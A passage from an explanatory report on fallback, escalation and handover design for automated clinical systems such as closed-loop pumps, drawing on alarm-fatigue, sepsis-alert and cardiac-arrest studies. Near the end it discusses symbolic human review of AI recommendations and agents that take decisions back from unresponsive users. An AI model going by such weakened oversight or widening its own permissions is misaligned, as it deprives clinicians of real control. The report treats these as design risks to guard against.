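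The first call should go to one named person, because staff who share a call may each leave it to the others. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 staff at three Swedish hospitals. Almost all of them felt that the whole team was responsible for monitor alarms. One physician said that alarms can keep beeping while the nurse is away because everyone else thinks the alarms are someone else's problem. Each team had a central screen for its patients' monitors, but the departments assigned nobody to watch it.

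Written rules could settle who responds, but many units don't have them. Almost all the intensive care nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said they had no formal rules for managing alarms and relied on habits learned from senior colleagues.

Who the system should call depends on what the patient needs first. If a norepinephrine pump loses its pressure signal, the bedside nurse can check the patient, reconnect the cable and set the rate. If a potassium result is missing, a nurse can hold back the next tablet, but only a prescriber can change the dose. In that case, the system should call both at once, because calling one after the other adds their response times together. Under the University of York guidance, hospitals should decide in advance whether a clinician monitoring an AI system needs a second opinion or higher authority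 before acting.

A bedside alarm only reaches people nearby, so a nurse elsewhere needs a message on a device they carry. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* reports that patients at one hospital were diagnosed sooner once it sent alerts to its telephone service, and sooner still when nurses received them on mobile phones. The hospital was also improving its sepsis care in other ways, so the phones may not be the only reason for the faster diagnoses.

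More direct evidence comes from a simulation in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, in which nurses wore a smartwatch that helped them judge which alarms to answer first. Their median response to alarms that needed action fell from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes, and the longest response fell from 63 to 26 minutes. They didn't spend significantly less time with their patients. The watch gave nurses both a new way to receive alarms and better information about them, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

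The channel also mustn't depend on whatever has failed. If the hospital's wireless network goes down and cuts off the pressure signal, a text message sent over the same network won't arrive. The bedside alarm needs to work without the network, and a second route, such as a wired nurse-call system, should carry the call outside the room.

### Acknowledgement and escalation

A call should count as acknowledged only when a person confirms that they are taking responsibility for it. A record that the message was delivered or opened doesn't show that anyone is coming. The system should also offer a "can't come" reply that passes the call on immediately, so the patient doesn't have to wait for a time limit to expire.

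For the norepinephrine pump, the sequence might look like this. The times are examples, and real ones have to fit within the longest wait that is safe for the patient.

| Event | What the system does |
|---|---|
| The pressure signal fails. | It sounds the bedside alarm and calls the patient's nurse. |
| One minute passes without an acknowledgement. | It also calls the charge nurse, who runs the shift. |
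| Three minutes pass without an acknowledgement. | It also calls the intensive care doctor on duty and a team outside the unit. |
| Someone accepts but hasn't reached the pump three minutes later. | It reopens the call and moves to the next person. |
| Someone takes control at the pump. | It ends the call and tells everyone who received it. |

Each step adds a person without removing the earlier ones, because the first nurse may become free before the doctor arrives. The fourth row covers a nurse who accepts the call in good faith but then meets an emergency in the corridor.

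If the nurse, the charge nurse and the doctor each miss one call in five, independently of one another, the chance that all three miss the same call is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But a cardiac arrest in the next room could occupy all three at once, so the true figure is probably higher. The last step should therefore include someone outside the unit.

### A bad message and a good one

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, describe a children's hospital where most clinical alarms sent the nurse a text containing the room number and the word "monitor". An equally uninformative message about the norepinephrine pump would be:

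> Room 12: pump alarm.

The nurse can't tell whether the syringe is running low or the controller has lost its signal, or whether the patient is still getting the drug. A nurse who has answered several needless pump alarms that morning may reasonably finish the current task before responding.

A better message for the same event would be:

> Room 12 lost its blood-pressure signal at 14:02. Set norepinephrine by hand before 14:12.  
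> The pump has stopped adjusting and will stay at 6 ml/h. The rate at noon was 4 ml/h.  
> The last pressure was 66. The first cuff reading is due at 14:03. The syringe will be empty at 14:50.  
> Reply COMING or CAN'T COME. The charge nurse will be called at 14:03.

The message starts with the fault, the decision and the deadline because a locked phone may show only the first line. It then gives what the pump is doing now and what it was giving earlier. The nurse can see from the noon rate that the patient has needed 50% more drug since then, which isn't clear from the pressure of 66. The nurse can also tell from the syringe time to bring a replacement.

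The message should be quick to read, so the full record belongs on the pump's own screen, where the nurse should find the vital-sign history and total dose that the FDA recommends showing after a change of mode. The deadline must also match how long a response can safely wait. If it is always ten minutes, even when an hour would be safe, staff will learn to ignore it.

### How quickly staff answer alarms

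Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 sessions involving 36 nurses and reviewed about 5,000 alarms. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly identified the patient's condition and led, or should have led, to an intervention or a consultation at the bedside. In the paediatric intensive care unit, 87.1% of clinical alarms were not actionable, and on the general ward, 99.0% were not. They then timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm when no clinician was with the patient.

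Johansson and colleagues measured how long staff in three emergency departments took to confirm an alarm on the monitor. The departments recorded 396,011 alarms in two months, 85% of them for technical problems such as loose sensors.

| Setting and alarm | Median response | Slowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Paediatric intensive care, potentially critical | 3.3 minutes | Over 14.4 minutes |
| Children's ward, potentially critical | 9.8 minutes | Over 22.4 minutes |
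| Emergency departments, high severity | 11 seconds | Over 33 seconds |
| Emergency departments, lower severity | 2.2 minutes | Over 14.6 minutes |

The Swedish figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because someone standing near a monitor can confirm an alarm before anyone treats the patient. The slowest quarter of responses matters more than the median when planning a fallback. If a pump on the children's ward called one nurse and never escalated, one patient in four might wait more than 22 minutes.

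Needless alarms are common elsewhere too. According to a report published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ, 2024), there are 42 to 155 alarms a day for each monitored child on a paediatric ward, and 1% or fewer are actionable. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* reports that less than 23% of alarms in intensive care units generally are actionable.

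Bonafide and colleagues found that nurses responded more slowly when the same patient had produced more needless alarms in the previous two hours. Alarm fatigue could explain this, but so could workload, which the study was too small to take into account. The researchers filmed only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., and where possible they first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms. The results therefore don't show how quickly nurses respond at night or on a quieter ward.

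In the same hospital's next study, researchers filmed 100 children for 551 hours, and only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. That article gives an average response time of 10.4 minutes for alarms in general, while Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* gives seven. But the average for actionable alarms was under one minute, which the hospital takes as a sign that nurses were good at predicting which alarms mattered.

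In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), nurses didn't respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room, usually because something about the situation reassured them. Only 7% of their responses led to an intervention. A nurse who has just seen a baby kick off a sensor has good reason to stay with a sicker child.

This skill may not carry over to fallback calls. Nurses learn from experience what a low-oxygen alarm usually means for a particular child, but a closed-loop pump may enter fallback too rarely for them to learn what that usually means. Fatigue could also slow responses during a shift. HealthExec reports that responses slowed by 15% with each hour worked, and at that rate they would take about three times as long after eight hours.

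Making the trigger more accurate may therefore help more than making the alarm louder. Only about 2% of triggers from the single-check monitor described earlier were real, close to the proportion of actionable alarms on the children's ward. If fallback calls are rare and usually justified, nurses have a reason to treat them differently from ordinary alarms. A hospital can check whether they do, without filming anyone, by sending a simulated critical alarm to a nurse's phone while discreet observers time the response, as Luo, McLoone and colleagues do.

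### Does a faster response save lives?

The best-known evidence on this question comes from sepsis alerts. TREWS, a system developed at Johns Hopkins, analyses patients' records for signs of sepsis and prompts a clinician to evaluate the patients it flags. In a 2022 study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine*, Adams and colleagues compared sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those who waited longer. After adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower in the group with the faster response.

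However, patients were not randomly assigned to a fast or slow response. A doctor who already suspects sepsis may have ordered tests before the alert appears and will probably confirm the alert quickly. A slow confirmation may mean that the case is confusing, the patient is frail or the department is full, and any of these could also raise the risk of death.

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, tested how much this could matter. Using past records from two health systems, they replaced the TREWS alert with coin flips, so it came at a random time and contained no information about the patient. Doctors often order a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis. The researchers put 60% of the patients who already had a raised lactate result in a "study" group and everyone else in a "control" group.

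Although the alert was meaningless, mortality was 3.3% in the study group and 6.4% in the controls at one health system, and 3.6% and 5.1% at the other. The difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for whether a lactate result existed. They had sorted patients by whether their doctors were already investigating sepsis.

This shows that a comparison like the one in the TREWS study can produce a mortality gap even if the alert has no benefit. It doesn't show that TREWS has no benefit, and the TREWS researchers have disputed the criticism. Two of the critics co-founded a company, Healcisio, and declared it as a competing interest. The FDA has since cleared TREWS for sale, according to PulmCCM, but that doesn't settle whether faster confirmation caused the lower mortality.

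If a hospital compares patients whose fallback calls staff answered quickly with those who waited, the results could mislead, because nurses may hurry to the sickest patients. A fast response could then even look harmful. Randomly assigning wards to different ways of calling staff would give a fairer comparison.

Staff can also ignore an alert. At one large health system, they acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. The paper attributes TREWS's better record partly to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design it, but notes that the two systems differ in several other ways.

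Escalation won't reliably get an answer if staff have learned to ignore calls. If each person acknowledges only 13% of calls, calling three people in turn gets an answer 1 − 0.87³ = 34% of the time, even if their decisions are independent.

### When many systems call at once

A hospital might have enough staff to answer one call at a time but not twenty at once. A blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed what can happen with driverless cars. A substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of intersections, so drivers had to swerve around them.

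Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before crossing. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they worked in smaller outages. On the day of a larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on streets that were already overloaded.

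During the outage, Waymo suspended its service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began updating the cars' software with information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and its training for first responders.

The software update reduces the number of requests instead of adding people to answer them. This makes sense if the cars could have crossed safely without help, but Waymo doesn't say how many requests they made, how long they waited or how often staff told a car not to go. Outsiders therefore can't judge how many of the checks were unnecessary. The update is also specific to power cuts, so another kind of disaster could still cause a spike in requests.

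Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, and Missy Cummings, another automated-vehicle specialist, argued that operators should need additional permits once their fleets pass a certain size. Waymo had more than 2,500 vehicles across its five service areas (LexisNexis, 2025). Koopman warned that an earthquake would have been a problem.

Average workload is a poor guide to this risk. Suppose an intensive care unit has 12 closed-loop pumps and each has 1.44 false triggers a day, as in the earlier example. That is about 17 calls a day, or one every 83 minutes, which looks manageable. But if a network fault cuts off every pressure signal, all 12 pumps call staff at once. With three nurses available and five minutes needed for each pump, the last three patients wait 15 minutes before a nurse attends to them.

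A simple formula gives the number of systems that staff can take over in time:

N = s × ⌊W / t⌋

Here *s* is the number of staff available, *W* is the longest safe wait, *t* is the time each takeover takes, and the brackets mean rounding down. With three nurses, a safe wait of 15 minutes and five minutes per pump, N = 3 × 3 = 9. The unit could bring in a fourth nurse, choose a fallback that stays safe for 20 minutes, or connect only nine patients. Only staff who can leave what they're doing should count toward *s*, and on a night shift that may be one person.

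The software can help by recognising a shared fault. It could then send one message, instead of 12 separate calls, to report that the unit has lost all its pressure signals and list the patients by how long each can safely wait. If staff answered calls in order of arrival, a nurse could go first to someone who can safely wait half an hour while another patient can wait only five minutes.

### Taking over after hours of automation

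When the nurse reaches the bed, the nurse needs to know who is in control, and the machine needs to be in the matching mode. The FDA warns of mode confusion, in which users misunderstand what the device is doing. For example, the nurse might reconnect the cable, see the pressure return to the screen and leave, assuming that the controller is adjusting the drug again. But the pump is still holding its fixed rate, so the dose will not change if the patient deteriorates an hour later.

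The FDA recommends that the interface show users the current mode, any change of mode, and the criteria for entering and leaving each mode. The pump could display "fixed rate, not adjusting" until someone changes the mode. The nurse should take control with a deliberate action at the pump, which then confirms that automatic commands have stopped. Otherwise the nurse and the controller might both change the dose, or neither might.

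Automation also reduces how much staff know about the patient, which the FDA calls loss of situational awareness. A nurse who adjusts a norepinephrine pump by hand notices each dose increase and will probably call a doctor if the increases continue. But if the controller has been raising the dose all night to hold the blood pressure steady, a nurse who takes over in the morning and looks only at the pressure may think the patient is stable.

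A graph of the dose beside the pressure would show the change, and the FDA recommends showing both current and past amounts. But the graph helps only if someone looks at it before an emergency. York advises scheduling checks often enough for staff to stay aware of the patient, but not so often that the automation saves no work. For this pump, staff could briefly check the dose trend every hour and also be called whenever the dose has risen by half.

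A nurse who rarely adjusts norepinephrine by hand may also lose skill, and so be slower or less accurate when the controller fails, which is often when the patient is hardest to manage. Practising on patients would maintain the skill but could mean worse control of their blood pressure. York recommends simulations and dry runs instead. Existing training may not be enough, even for basic equipment. One intensive care nurse quoted in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said, "No training has ever told me what the ventilator alarm sounds like."

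### Oversight in name only

Even when someone responds, the handover record doesn't prove that they made a decision. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* observed that a "human in the loop" often provides symbolic reassurance more than real protection. The article comes from CureIS Healthcare, a vendor with an interest in the problem, but its example is easy to recognise.

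At a large health insurer, an AI system may make thousands of recommendations about claims a day. Reviewers concentrate on the complex ones, skim the rest and approve them as a batch, and the system records a name and a time. A reviewer who received 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day would have about 29 seconds for each. A nurse does the equivalent at the bedside by accepting a call, silencing the alarm and leaving the fixed rate running without checking the patient.

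Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review any insurance denial based on medical necessity and exercise independent judgement. The law rules out approving such denials in bulk, but it can't ensure that the director has enough time or knows enough about the case.

Knight recommends showing reviewers the facts and rules behind each recommendation, along with any uncertainty, and tracking how often they override the system. A low override rate could mean the system is almost always right or that reviewers approve everything, so it needs to be compared with the error rate found in an independent audit. If the audit finds that 3% of recommendations are wrong but reviewers reject only 0.3%, they are catching at most a tenth of the errors.

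The nurse also needs to be able to change the treatment when a pump is in fallback. The pump could require a new rate and a current blood pressure instead of offering a single "approve" button. This takes a little longer, and someone in a hurry could copy the existing rate without thinking, but the record would at least show whether the nurse had checked the pressure. In an emergency, the nurse must be able to change the rate first and fill in the details later.

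Asking staff to review every action carefully would recreate the insurer's queue. If reminders and other low-risk actions continue without a signature, staff have more time for the decisions that need one. Someone still has to audit the automatic actions, but checking a sample properly is more useful than approving thousands of actions without time to consider them.

### Returning to automatic control

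Before automation resumes, the nurse has to enter any treatment given by hand so that it counts toward the limit on the total dose. Suppose a fluid pump has a limit of 500 ml and delivered 200 ml before its sensor failed. The nurse then gives 250 ml by hand. If nobody enters that amount, the pump can still deliver 300 ml, and the patient could receive 750 ml in total.

The restart can also cause a sudden change in dose. Some controllers keep a running total of past errors, which may be out of date after half an hour of manual control. If the nurse has settled on 8 ml of norepinephrine per hour but the old total corresponds to 6, the pump could cut the rate by a quarter as soon as automation resumes. Engineers avoid this by resetting the total so that the controller's first command matches the nurse's current rate.

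York's "hot standby" option allows a trial before the controller takes over again. For ten minutes, the controller reads the restored signal and calculates a rate, but the nurse's setting stays in force. If the controller calculates 8.2 ml per hour while the nurse is giving 8, the two roughly agree. If it calculates 14, the sensor may still be wrong or the controller may lack information that the nurse has, and someone should find out which before handing back control.

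The nurse should then approve the return to automatic adjustment, and the screen should confirm that it has resumed. The FDA recommends that devices log every change of mode and count how often clinicians intervene, and York wants hospitals to review any handover that leads to harm or a near miss. If the log shows that the system went back into fallback within minutes of resuming automatic adjustment, the original fault probably remains, and the patient should stay on manual control until staff have replaced the cable or the sensor.

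## Limiting the wait when delay does harm

Until someone takes over, the patient gets only the care that the fallback provides, and withholding the rest can do harm. A randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals ended early because a blocking alert had delayed treatment.

### The prescription that wouldn't go through

The trial concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding much more likely in patients on warfarin. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered the two together, but some clinicians kept ordering both. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the trial in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. Starting in August 2006, their team randomly assigned 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to either the usual phone calls or an alert that blocked the order for the second drug.

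The alert was a "nearly" hard stop because clinicians could get round it by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems.

The researchers counted a success when the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 times an alert would have appeared in the control group. The effect was strongest in the first three months and then weakened.

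But four patients in the alert group missed treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient didn't get it to prevent infection. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, and Penn Medicine said none of the four was harmed. The ethics board still considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. It had earlier questioned whether it was ethical to deny the control group the alert.

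Four patients is a small number, but the alerts in that group had involved only 52 patients. The measure of success also didn't separate helpful blocks from harmful ones, because a doctor who gave up on a necessary antibiotic counted the same as one who found a safer drug. Strom and Schinnar say it isn't clear whether the benefit of fewer dangerous combinations outweighed the delays.

Most alerts seem to help. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. It singles out two exceptions, the Pennsylvania trial and a study in which wound infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

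A call to the pharmacy takes minutes, yet three of the delays lasted one to three days, which suggests that people lost track of the blocked orders. The alert included an instruction for the clinician to phone, but a safer system would also call a pharmacist automatically and keep the order on a list of open decisions until someone had dealt with it.

### How quickly delay does harm

A delay of minutes can be fatal. In ventricular fibrillation, a form of cardiac arrest, the heart quivers instead of pumping, and the patient needs an electric shock. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, analysed 3,723 witnessed arrests of this kind that happened outside hospital in the Netherlands. Of the patients who got their first shock less than six minutes after the emergency call, 70% survived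 to leave hospital, compared with 33% of those who waited ten minutes or more.

After adjustment for differences such as age and location, each extra minute was associated with a 6% relative reduction in the probability of survival. A patient with a 70% chance would therefore have about 66% after one more minute and 38% after ten.

The study can't prove that the delay caused the whole difference. Stieglis and colleagues usually had to count from the emergency call because they didn't know exactly when the heart had stopped, and they couldn't measure the quality of chest compressions. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Association Between Epinephrine Administration Timing and Outcomes in Adult Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, found 4.2% lower odds of survival for each minute's delay to adrenaline in patients whose heart rhythm a shock can't correct. It compares different patients treated at different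 times, so it also can't show how much one patient would gain from an earlier dose.

In sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the relevant delays last hours. *Presenting Symptoms and Antibiotic Timing Among Hospitalized Adults With Presumed Sepsis*, by Conlon, Seelye and colleagues (2026), covers 29,647 adults at 67 Michigan hospitals. They counted antibiotics as timely if given within three hours of arrival for patients with low blood pressure and within five hours for everyone else. After adjustment, 18.9% of patients who received timely antibiotics died within 30 days, compared with 21.0% of the others.

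Among patients without low blood pressure, the difference was 2.2 percentage points between median waits of 2.4 and 7.8 hours, or roughly 0.4 points per hour. For a patient in cardiac arrest with a 70% chance of survival, one minute's delay lowers that chance by about 4 points, ten times the effect of an hour's delay in the first group. This comparison is crude and assumes that delay caused both differences, but it shows why one time limit can't suit every condition.

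Among patients with low blood pressure, the difference was only 0.8 points and could easily be due to chance. Conlon and colleagues warn against concluding that speed doesn't matter for these patients. The late group's median wait was only 4.5 hours, and when the researchers treated time as a continuous variable, mortality rose steeply between the first and sixth hours.

Delay can also look more harmful than it is when the patients who wait longer are sicker. *Optimal timing of antibiotics administration for sepsis or septic shock* (Hsieh, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) found that 35.9% of patients treated within an hour at one hospital in Taiwan died in hospital, compared with 47.4% of those treated later. But septic shock was more common in the later group, and after adjustment the early group's risk of death at any given time was only about 6% lower.

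The harm may also grow unevenly. Hsieh and colleagues found that risk rose more noticeably after about three hours. *Delays to Antibiotics in the Emergency Department and Risk of Mortality*, a study of 19,515 children with sepsis, found that deaths increased when antibiotics came more than 330 minutes after arrival. Other results are mixed. *Timing of antibiotic initiation in sepsis and neutropenic fever*, a review of 42 articles, includes eight studies in which timing was linked to mortality only at certain time points or in certain groups of patients.

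Guidelines already set different waits for different patients. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026) recommends antibiotics within an hour if the patient may be in septic shock, or probably has sepsis even without shock. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, doctors have up to three hours to investigate. If infection is unlikely and there is no shock, it suggests holding off on antibiotics and monitoring the patient. The panel rates the certainty of the evidence for all these time limits as "very low".

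These studies concern treatments that hadn't started, but a pump in fallback is continuing a treatment already under way, so designers can't use the figures as harm rates for a fixed infusion. They need estimates for the particular treatment, including whether the harm stays constant or rises after a certain time.

### Calculating the expected harm

To compare the options, designers need to estimate how much harm each one does per minute and how likely the patient is to be still waiting:

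Expected harm = immediate harm + Σ (harm rate in minute *t* × chance that nobody has arrived before minute *t*)

The immediate harm is the harm the option causes as soon as it begins, such as a disturbance from a sudden change in dose. The sum adds up the harm over the waiting period.

Suppose an intensive care patient is breathing unaided under sedation when the pump's controller loses the signal that guides the dose. Staff arrive in 2 minutes in 80% of cases and in 20 minutes in the rest. If the pump stops, the patient becomes agitated and may pull out a line, which we count as 5 units of harm a minute. If the pump holds its rate, the harm is 1 unit a minute for the first ten minutes. After that, the drug has built up enough to threaten the patient's breathing, and the harm rises to 8 units a minute. The units are invented, and we assume that neither option adds any harm at the moment it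 is chosen.

Every patient waits for the first two minutes. After that, only one in five is still waiting, so the harm in each later minute is multiplied by 0.2.

| Option | Minutes 1–2 | Minutes 3–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 2 × 5 = 10 | 8 × 5 × 0.2 = 8 | 10 × 5 × 0.2 = 10 | 28 |
| Fallback without a limit | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 10 × 8 × 0.2 = 16 | 19.6 |
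| Fallback for 10 minutes, then stop | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 10 × 5 × 0.2 = 10 | 13.6 |
| Fallback, and a second call brings someone by minute 8 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 6 × 1 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 0 | 3.2 |

Fallback is better than stopping even without a limit, but most of its harm comes in the last ten minutes, which only one patient in five reaches. Designers who used the average wait of 5.6 minutes would miss this, because if every patient waited exactly that long, unlimited fallback would cause 5.6 units of harm instead of 19.6. Long waits do happen, as the response times measured on the children's ward showed.

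The second call makes the biggest difference, but the figures in the table hold only if it always works. If it failed one time in four, the expected harm would be 5.8 units, still less than half the harm expected with the time limit alone. The call would also reduce the harm if the pump had stopped, from 28 units to 16.

The calculation also depends on whether the wait ends when the nurse arrives or when the nurse takes over. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate AI agents, measures time to acknowledgement separately from time to "competent control". If a nurse needs three minutes at the bedside to understand the situation and take over, the waits become 5 and 23 minutes. The harm rises to 43 units for stopping, 26.8 for unlimited fallback and 19 for fallback with a limit.

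### When stopping is better

Changing one number at a time shows what would make stopping the better choice:

| Change | Stop at once | Fallback without a limit | Fallback for 10 minutes, then stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 19.6 | 13.6 |
| Late staff take 40 minutes instead of 20 | 48 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Stopping costs 3 units a minute | 16.8 | 19.6 | 9.6 |
| Stopping costs 0.5 units a minute | 2.8 | 19.6 | 4.6 |
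| Entering fallback does 20 units of harm at once | 28 | 39.6 | 33.6 |

Stopping is better than unlimited fallback if the late staff take more than 34 minutes to respond, or if the loss from stopping is less than 3.5 units a minute. In the second and third rows, however, fallback with a limit is still the best of the three options.

Stopping is better than both kinds of fallback only in the last two rows. If stopping a treatment does 0.5 units of harm a minute, the patient can easily do without it for a while. The last row resembles the Cruise crash, where the fallback manoeuvre injured the pedestrian within seconds.

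The best time to end a fallback is when it starts to do more harm per minute than the next option. That time doesn't depend on how fast staff usually arrive, because the chance that the patient is still waiting is the same for both options. In the example, the fallback's harm rate jumps from 1 to 8 at ten minutes, while the rate for stopping is 5, so ten minutes is the right limit however well the ward is staffed.

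The exception is when stopping itself does harm. For a patient who is still waiting at ten minutes, stopping the drug saves 3 units of harm a minute for ten minutes, or 30 in total. If suddenly withdrawing the drug did 40 units of harm, it would be better to continue it and put the effort into finding someone to decide.

Hospitals won't have precise numbers for most treatments, but they may not need them. If neither option does immediate harm, choosing between stopping now and stopping in ten minutes only requires judging which does less harm during those ten minutes. Designers can then check whether the answer changes at the highest and lowest plausible values.

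The average harm can also be low even when some patients are badly hurt. With the ten-minute limit, the expected harm is 13.6 units, but a patient whose staff come late suffers 60. If 60 units means permanent injury, the hospital may reasonably refuse to connect such patients unless a second person can always reach them in time.

### When nobody answers before the limit

When the limit expires, the system should take a next step that a clinician approved in advance and keep calling for help. For the sedated patient, the pump would stop the infusion, while the oxygen supply, monitoring and alarm would stay on. For a patient who depends on norepinephrine, stopping the drug could be worse than continuing at a fixed rate that is increasingly out of date, so the next step might be a simple controller that uses blood pressure readings from a cuff. Similarly, when the MiniMed pump reaches its 90-minute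 limit, it switches to another way of delivering insulin.

A decision must stay open if nobody has answered when the waiting period expires. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a system for coordinating groups of AI agents, doesn't treat a missing answer as acceptance. It refers the matter to the responsible agent's superior, with the original request and the available evidence. Before a wait begins, it also checks that the person or agent it is asking can answer without first needing something from the one who asked. Without such a check, a hospital's system could wait for a pharmacist before requesting a test, while the pharmacist waited for the test result before approving a dose.

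Planning these steps in advance is an old idea in research on software agents. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011) describe office assistants that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a research group. In an early version, an assistant could only decide alone or hand the decision to its user and wait. They report that this approach "failed dramatically" because a user might not respond, and other people's plans depended on the answer.

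The later version planned a sequence of handovers, with steps in between to allow more time for a decision, such as telling everyone that a meeting would start late. Scerri and colleagues point out that one longer postponement can be less disruptive than several short ones. On a ward, the system could gain time by asking any nearby nurse to stay with the sedated patient. That nurse may not be authorised to choose a new dose but can notice slow breathing and call for help.

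The assistants could also take a decision back from a user who didn't reply. This is reasonable for a meeting, but not for a dose change that the system has held for a clinician. Scerri and colleagues added constraints that let users forbid particular actions regardless of the calculation's result, and a hospital would need the same protection for consequential decisions.

The system should also ask early instead of waiting until the limit is near. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is only sometimes available. Each agent can search for missing information, ask the person, or carry on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In this model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because it can keep working while it waits for an answer. In 864 simulated cases, the paper's method for coordinating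 the agents cut costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules for when to ask.

Wang and colleagues also showed that ranking each question separately can't always give the best order for answering them. Their model assumes that every period of delay does the same harm, but a patient's risk may rise suddenly. Suppose one nurse needs five minutes at each of two pumps. Delay harms patient A at a rate of 1 unit per minute now, but the rate will jump to 8 in a minute. Patient B's rate is steady at 5. If A waits, the harm is 1 + 4 × 8 = 33 units, and if B waits, it is 5 × 5 = 25. The nurse should go to A first, even though B is in more danger at that moment.

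In the model, an agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. A pump shouldn't withdraw its question just because its signal has returned, since a nurse still has to approve the switch back to automatic control.

If staff can't arrive fast enough, the hospital can authorise more people to act. In the Dutch study of cardiac arrest, 62% of the first shocks came from automated external defibrillators, which analyse the heart rhythm and guide people without specialist training. Dispatchers sent police officers and firefighters, and alerted volunteers by text message. Letting more people act works here because the device limits what they can do. On a ward, the hospital might similarly allow any nurse to stop a particular infusion, but not to increase it.

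### Breaking the glass

Sometimes a clinician is present but lacks permission to act. For example, a doctor treating an unconscious patient may need to know about allergies, but the hospital's software may restrict the patient's allergy record to another team. Many record systems therefore have an emergency override called "break the glass", named after alarms behind glass panels.

The clinician gets access without waiting for approval. *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record* lists the usual safeguards: the clinician must give a reason, the software logs the access, and someone reviews it later. The expected-harm rule supports immediate access when a few minutes without the record could be fatal and an improper look at it would do less harm. The later review can deter misuse, although it can't restore the patient's privacy.

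The safeguard weakens if staff use the override routinely. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a study of access control in Norway, in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of all users, used self-authorisation to open about half of 100,000 patient records. Reviewing those 50,000 records at five minutes each would take more than 4,000 hours. Such frequent use also suggests that the ordinary permissions didn't match how staff worked.

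Automated medicine cabinets have an override that lets nurses take out a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. A review of research on these cabinets, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reports that nurses often used the override in cases that weren't urgent, partly because of unclear rules and queues at the cabinet. One suggested remedy is to allow the override only for specified clinical reasons, which would also show the hospital why nurses were using it.

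The Pennsylvania alert had an exemption of this kind for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, and clinicians used it only seven times. It was too narrow to cover the patient who waited three days for the antibiotic. Clinicians were supposed to phone the pharmacy in other urgent cases, but that didn't prevent the delay. A better override might have released one dose as soon as the doctor entered an urgent reason, and called a pharmacist to review the order before the second dose was due.

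Only people should be able to use an override like this, because a safety trigger should never widen an AI system's own permissions. The system can notify the clinician that the override exists and prepare the record of its use, but the clinician has to decide whether the emergency is real.

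## Language-model agents that talk to patients or act in records

The model does nearly all of a language-model agent's work. It interprets what the patient types, chooses the next step, writes the reply and reports what it has done. If the model is at fault, a nurse who reads only its summary may repeat its mistake. When a pump loses its pressure signal, by contrast, its motor and alarm still work, and the nurse knows which part has failed.

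An agent that can no longer change prescriptions or records can still harm a patient by telling them that a dangerous symptom is nothing to worry about.

A language-model agent's tasks have many steps that depend on one another. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it finishes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. An early mistake can also make every later step wrong, however well the agent carries it out, as when the agent opens the record of another patient with the same name.

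### Three ways to restrict an agent

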